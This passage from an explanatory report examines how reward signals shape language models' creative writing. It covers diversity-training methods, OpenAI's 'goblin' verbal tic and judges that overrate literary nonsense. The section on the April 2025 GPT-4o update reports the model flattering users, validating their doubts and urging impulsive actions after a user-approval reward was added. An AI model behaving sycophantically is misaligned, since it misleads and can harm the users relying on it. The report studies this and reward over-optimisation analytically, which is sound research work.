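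DARLING, the method Li and colleagues propose in the paper with the Llama experiment, replaces distance with a classifier that labels two drafts as equivalent or different. Two jokes that depend on the double meaning of "bug" count as one, so different wording gets no credit for variety unless the idea also changes.

| Llama model | Distinct answers per prompt | Rating on EQ-Bench creative writing |
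|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 5.28 | 636 |
| 8B, GRPO on quality alone | 2.08 | 659 |
| 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| 70B, before training | 2.95 | 737 |
| 70B, GRPO on quality alone | 2.31 | 1,261 |
| 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 1,531 |

DARLING improved variety and judged quality together, which suggests that writing can improve without the usual loss of variety. But its classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers, so the first column partly measures what training rewarded. When Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING, the number of distinct answers among 64 rose only from 18.1 to 20.5, and embedding distance fell slightly. They used a different reward model and a different policy, and either may explain the weaker result.

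Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward variety only in drafts that pass a quality threshold, as in the last row of the four-draft table. Their method, DivLM, checks whether a story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no commentary on itself. A story that meets at least two of these requirements and isn't badly malformed also earns points for variety. A language model labels the genre, tone and style of ten stories for the same prompt, and the reward is highest when the labels are spread evenly. A story also earns points for using names that appear in few of the others.

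Before this reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model further on novels and stories. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole process raised average embedding distance from 0.125 to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for human stories. Reinforcement learning without the extra training on fiction raised it to only 0.167. An even spread of labels is an odd target for some prompts, though. A request for a ghost story doesn't call for romances or westerns, and only the check on following the prompt discourages them.

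Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also tried embedding distance as the variety reward. Distance rose to 0.230, slightly above DivLM's, but variety in style fell below the original model's. Human ratings also disagreed with embedding distance. Diversified DPO, an earlier method, had the largest distance, 0.236, but hardly any of its stories reached an ending. Readers who rated sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5 gave it 1.8 for quality and 3.0 for variety, compared with 4.0 and 3.9 for DivLM. They didn't rate the original model, so the human scores show only that DivLM beat the other trained versions.

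### Training the hints instead of the writer

Rewarding a model for an unusual story makes it more likely to write that story again, which makes the story less unusual. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox. To avoid it, they leave the writing model unchanged and train a second model to write a short hint for each prompt, such as advice to describe one object that shouldn't exist in the story's era. The writing model then receives the prompt and the hint together.

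For each prompt, the hint model writes eight hints, and the writer produces eight answers from each. A hint's reward is the product of several terms, so the hint must do well on all of them. Its answers should be good and should differ from one another, from answers from other hints, and from what the writer produced before training. The hint itself should suit its prompt and differ from the other hints.

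The method was tested by generating 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt, discarding any that were poor or too close to the original model's answers, and counting the distinct answers left.

| Method, with Qwen3-8B as the writer | Without a reward for departing from the original answers | With that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified GRPO | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| Trained hints | 16.1 | 22.8 |

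An untrained Qwen3-8B writing the hints reached only 4.5, so most of the gain came from training. More computation didn't close the gap for diversified GRPO. When its groups grew from 8 drafts to 64, answers moved further from the originals, but quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 and the total number of distinct answers dropped from 33.4 to 24.5.

The hints also worked on writer models that were not used in training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers among 64 rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and quality improved slightly. The extra step adds computation to every answer, and a hint can't give a model skills it lacks.

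"Novel" in this test means unlike Qwen's own earlier answers, which is a much lower standard than being new to a reader. Many of the prompts aren't literary, and one asks for a four-character password. A reward model again supplies the quality term in training, and another language model scores quality in the evaluation. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the failings of both. If the reward model overrates sentimental epilogues, for example, the highest-scoring hints will be those that lead to 64 different stories, each with a sentimental epilogue.

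## Observations of deployed models

The training runs described so far took place in research projects, where the researchers chose the judge and could inspect its scores. Commercial models reach far more people. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a habit that appears in one answer in a thousand will annoy many readers. But developers keep most details of their training private, so outsiders can count the habits in a deployed model's texts but can't look up which reward favoured them.

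### What developers disclose about their judges

Some developers use the model they are training as its own judge on questions with no checkable answer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) evaluated its own answers against written criteria, a method called a self-critique rubric. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-V3 similarly gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by combining several votes. On RewardBench, a general test of judges, taking the majority of six votes raised its accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%. The gain came from reasoning, safety and difficult chat questions, and none of the test's four categories covers literary quality.

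Voting over repeated judgments can't correct a bias that the judge shows every time, and it barely helped the Writing-Zero judge. A model that judges its own writing also probably favors the same things when judging as when writing. If it ends too many stories on a neat moral, it may well overrate stories that end that way.

OpenAI combines several reward signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company chooses these signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI adds that the signals' relative weights shape the final behaviour and that each signal has its quirks. It doesn't publish the weights or say which signals apply to a poem.

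### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one of these quirks, in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

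Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", had an instruction to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

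The instruction alone could have caused some of this, since a request for playful language may lead a model to mention goblins without any special training. But mentions had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

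OpenAI sensibly compared outputs for the same task, since a higher average across tasks might only mean that creatures turn up in tasks where scores are high anyway. The goblin outputs may still have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same text again could test this, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report the size of the difference in reward or what kind of judge produced it.

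The difference in reward needn't have been large. OpenAI doesn't name its training algorithm, but under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, a lead of a tenth of a point can produce a full-sized update in favour of the response that mentions the goblin.

### How the habit spread and outlived its reward

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. During training, however, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. For instance, if the share of outputs mentioning goblins rose from 4% to 8% with the prompt, it might rise from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of output, so an update made under one prompt can change what the model writes under another.

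The habit could also spread through reused data. OpenAI uses some of the outputs a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has filled these outputs with goblins, fine-tuning on them trains the model to produce more. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of frogs were legitimate.

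GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause of this habit, so the contaminated examples were already in its data. OpenAI does not report a comparison with a version trained without those examples, which would show how much they contributed to the habit.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filtering automatically generated and templated pages out of the web text used for pre-training, to reduce the risk of model collapse, the deterioration that can follow when models learn from other models' output. A filter on web pages wouldn't catch goblins in outputs that a developer has chosen to reuse.

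OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

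Such an instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's weights. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid their favourite character names, the models adopted new ones. A ban on all animals leaves fewer substitutes, though a model could still switch to another kind of metaphor. Filtering by word is also awkward for fiction, because a story about a troll has to mention the troll. OpenAI doesn't say whether its filter exempts such stories.

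The investigators could search for a particular word, but many problems in fiction can't be found that way. For example, a policy that always reconciles its characters on the last page may use different words each time. To find the reward behind that habit, someone would first have to suspect the habit, and then a classifier or a human reader would have to label the outputs.

### A reward based on users' approval

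A year before the goblin post, OpenAI had a more serious problem with its rewards. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

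OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy.

A small change in the reward weights can reverse which reply training favors. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem, and the policy drafts one frank reply and one gushing reply. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while the gushing reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 30% of the weight on approval, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 0.71 to 0.69. With 40%, the gushing reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes gushing more likely.

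The same arithmetic suggests how testing changes separately can miss a problem. Two changes that each shift the balance slightly can be harmless alone but harmful together. OpenAI had tested the update's changes individually, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial.

The evidence about the cause is weaker here than in the goblin case. Restoring the old model undid every change at once, so it can't show which one caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training a version without the thumbs-up reward. In its first account, published days earlier, OpenAI said in general terms that it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that they did so broadly.

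The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned with its tone and style. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

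Another weakness of the user trial was that it measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model was being trained to win with the new reward. If flattery earns approval during training, it should also earn it in the trial. The same problem arises when a training judge and a gold judge share an error, though here the judges were people. Replacing a language-model judge with human ratings therefore doesn't remove the danger of over-optimisation, especially when the ratings are quick reactions to single answers.

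After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and consider an early trial for volunteers. Hands-on use also prompted the first count of goblins in model output that November, after complaints and one researcher's own encounters with them.

### GPT models as judges of literary nonsense

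In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, argued that the model's stories sounded literary but were incoherent. He also argued that OpenAI had optimised the model for the approval of other language models instead of human readers.

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP news agency report in The Star, describes a 2026 experiment in which Heilig tested how GPT models judge prose. He began with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each out of 10. One of the most extreme versions includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent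 hum".

The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning enabled. Heilig also added nonsense to arguments he asked the models to evaluate, which could shift their verdicts in either direction. This is more troubling than a high rating for a strange sentence, because the quality of an argument is less a matter of taste.

AFP says that Heilig repeated the tests many times but does not give the number of trials or the average ratings. The research had not yet been peer reviewed, and AFP mentions no independent replication and no reply from OpenAI. Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his published test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them, but the model could also have learned the phrases from web pages about his earlier experiment.

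The baseline sentence, "It was raining", is clear but hardly literary, so human readers asked about literary quality might also prefer something stranger. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told AFP that he wasn't sure people are so very different from the models. Human readers would need to rate Heilig's texts to settle this, and AFP describes no such ratings.

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) compared how language models and people rated pseudo-profound statements, which sound deep but mean little. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, the models' average rating was 3.70 and people's was 2.56. When the prompt included examples, GPT-4's ratings no longer differed significantly from people's, but the other models still rated the statements too highly.

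Those models are now very old, and the result is less damaging for training than it looks. Most of them also rated other kinds of statement higher than people did, while following the same broad pattern. Under GRPO, a judge does no harm by rating every draft too high by the same amount. Heilig's result, however, concerns the order of the ratings, and a judge that rates nonsense above plain prose sends training in the wrong direction whenever a group contains both.

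*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a different model. A DeepSeek reasoning model sorted 30 real texts into six levels of quality, from canonical literature to anonymous forum posts. It put an average of 79.3% of them at the right level over five runs, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. The task was easier than Heilig's in some respects. The model had probably seen the canonical texts in training, classics are very different from forum posts, and the texts were real rather than nonsense built to sound literary.

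Moëll also examined the model's written reasoning and found that it gave intention more weight than correctness. That is a reasonable way to judge literature, and it lets a judge credit a deliberately broken sentence, but it could also lead the judge to mistake random words for a bold choice. This might explain how a model can sort real texts well and still overrate nonsense, though nobody has tested this on Heilig's phrases.

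### From a judge's errors to a model's style

Heilig's tests are evidence that GPT models overrate some nonsense. His explanation of GPT-5's fiction also requires that OpenAI used judges with this weakness to reward stories, and that those rewards changed how GPT-5 writes. OpenAI's public description of its rewards is too general to confirm either.

The mechanism is credible, since Qwen's jokes turned absurd when GPT-4.1 was the judge and the "galactic" stories matched a reward model's preferences. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5 favors ornate phrases both when it writes and when it judges, because it is the same model trained on the same texts. This tendency could appear in its stories and ratings even if no judge had ever rewarded its fiction.

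Heilig also warns that such errors could pass from one version to the next as models evaluate each other's work. In the goblin case, the habit did outlast the reward that encouraged it, but OpenAI found it in reused training examples, which can pass on a habit even if the next model's judges are sound.

Outsiders could test part of the explanation by training an open model to write stories with a GPT model as the judge, then asking readers whether the stories become less coherent. This would show whether such a judge can have that effect, but OpenAI would have to repeat its goblin audit on fiction to find out whether it happened to GPT-5. It could take stories that GPT-5 wrote for the same prompt during training, have readers mark the incoherent metaphors, and check whether the stories containing them received higher rewards.
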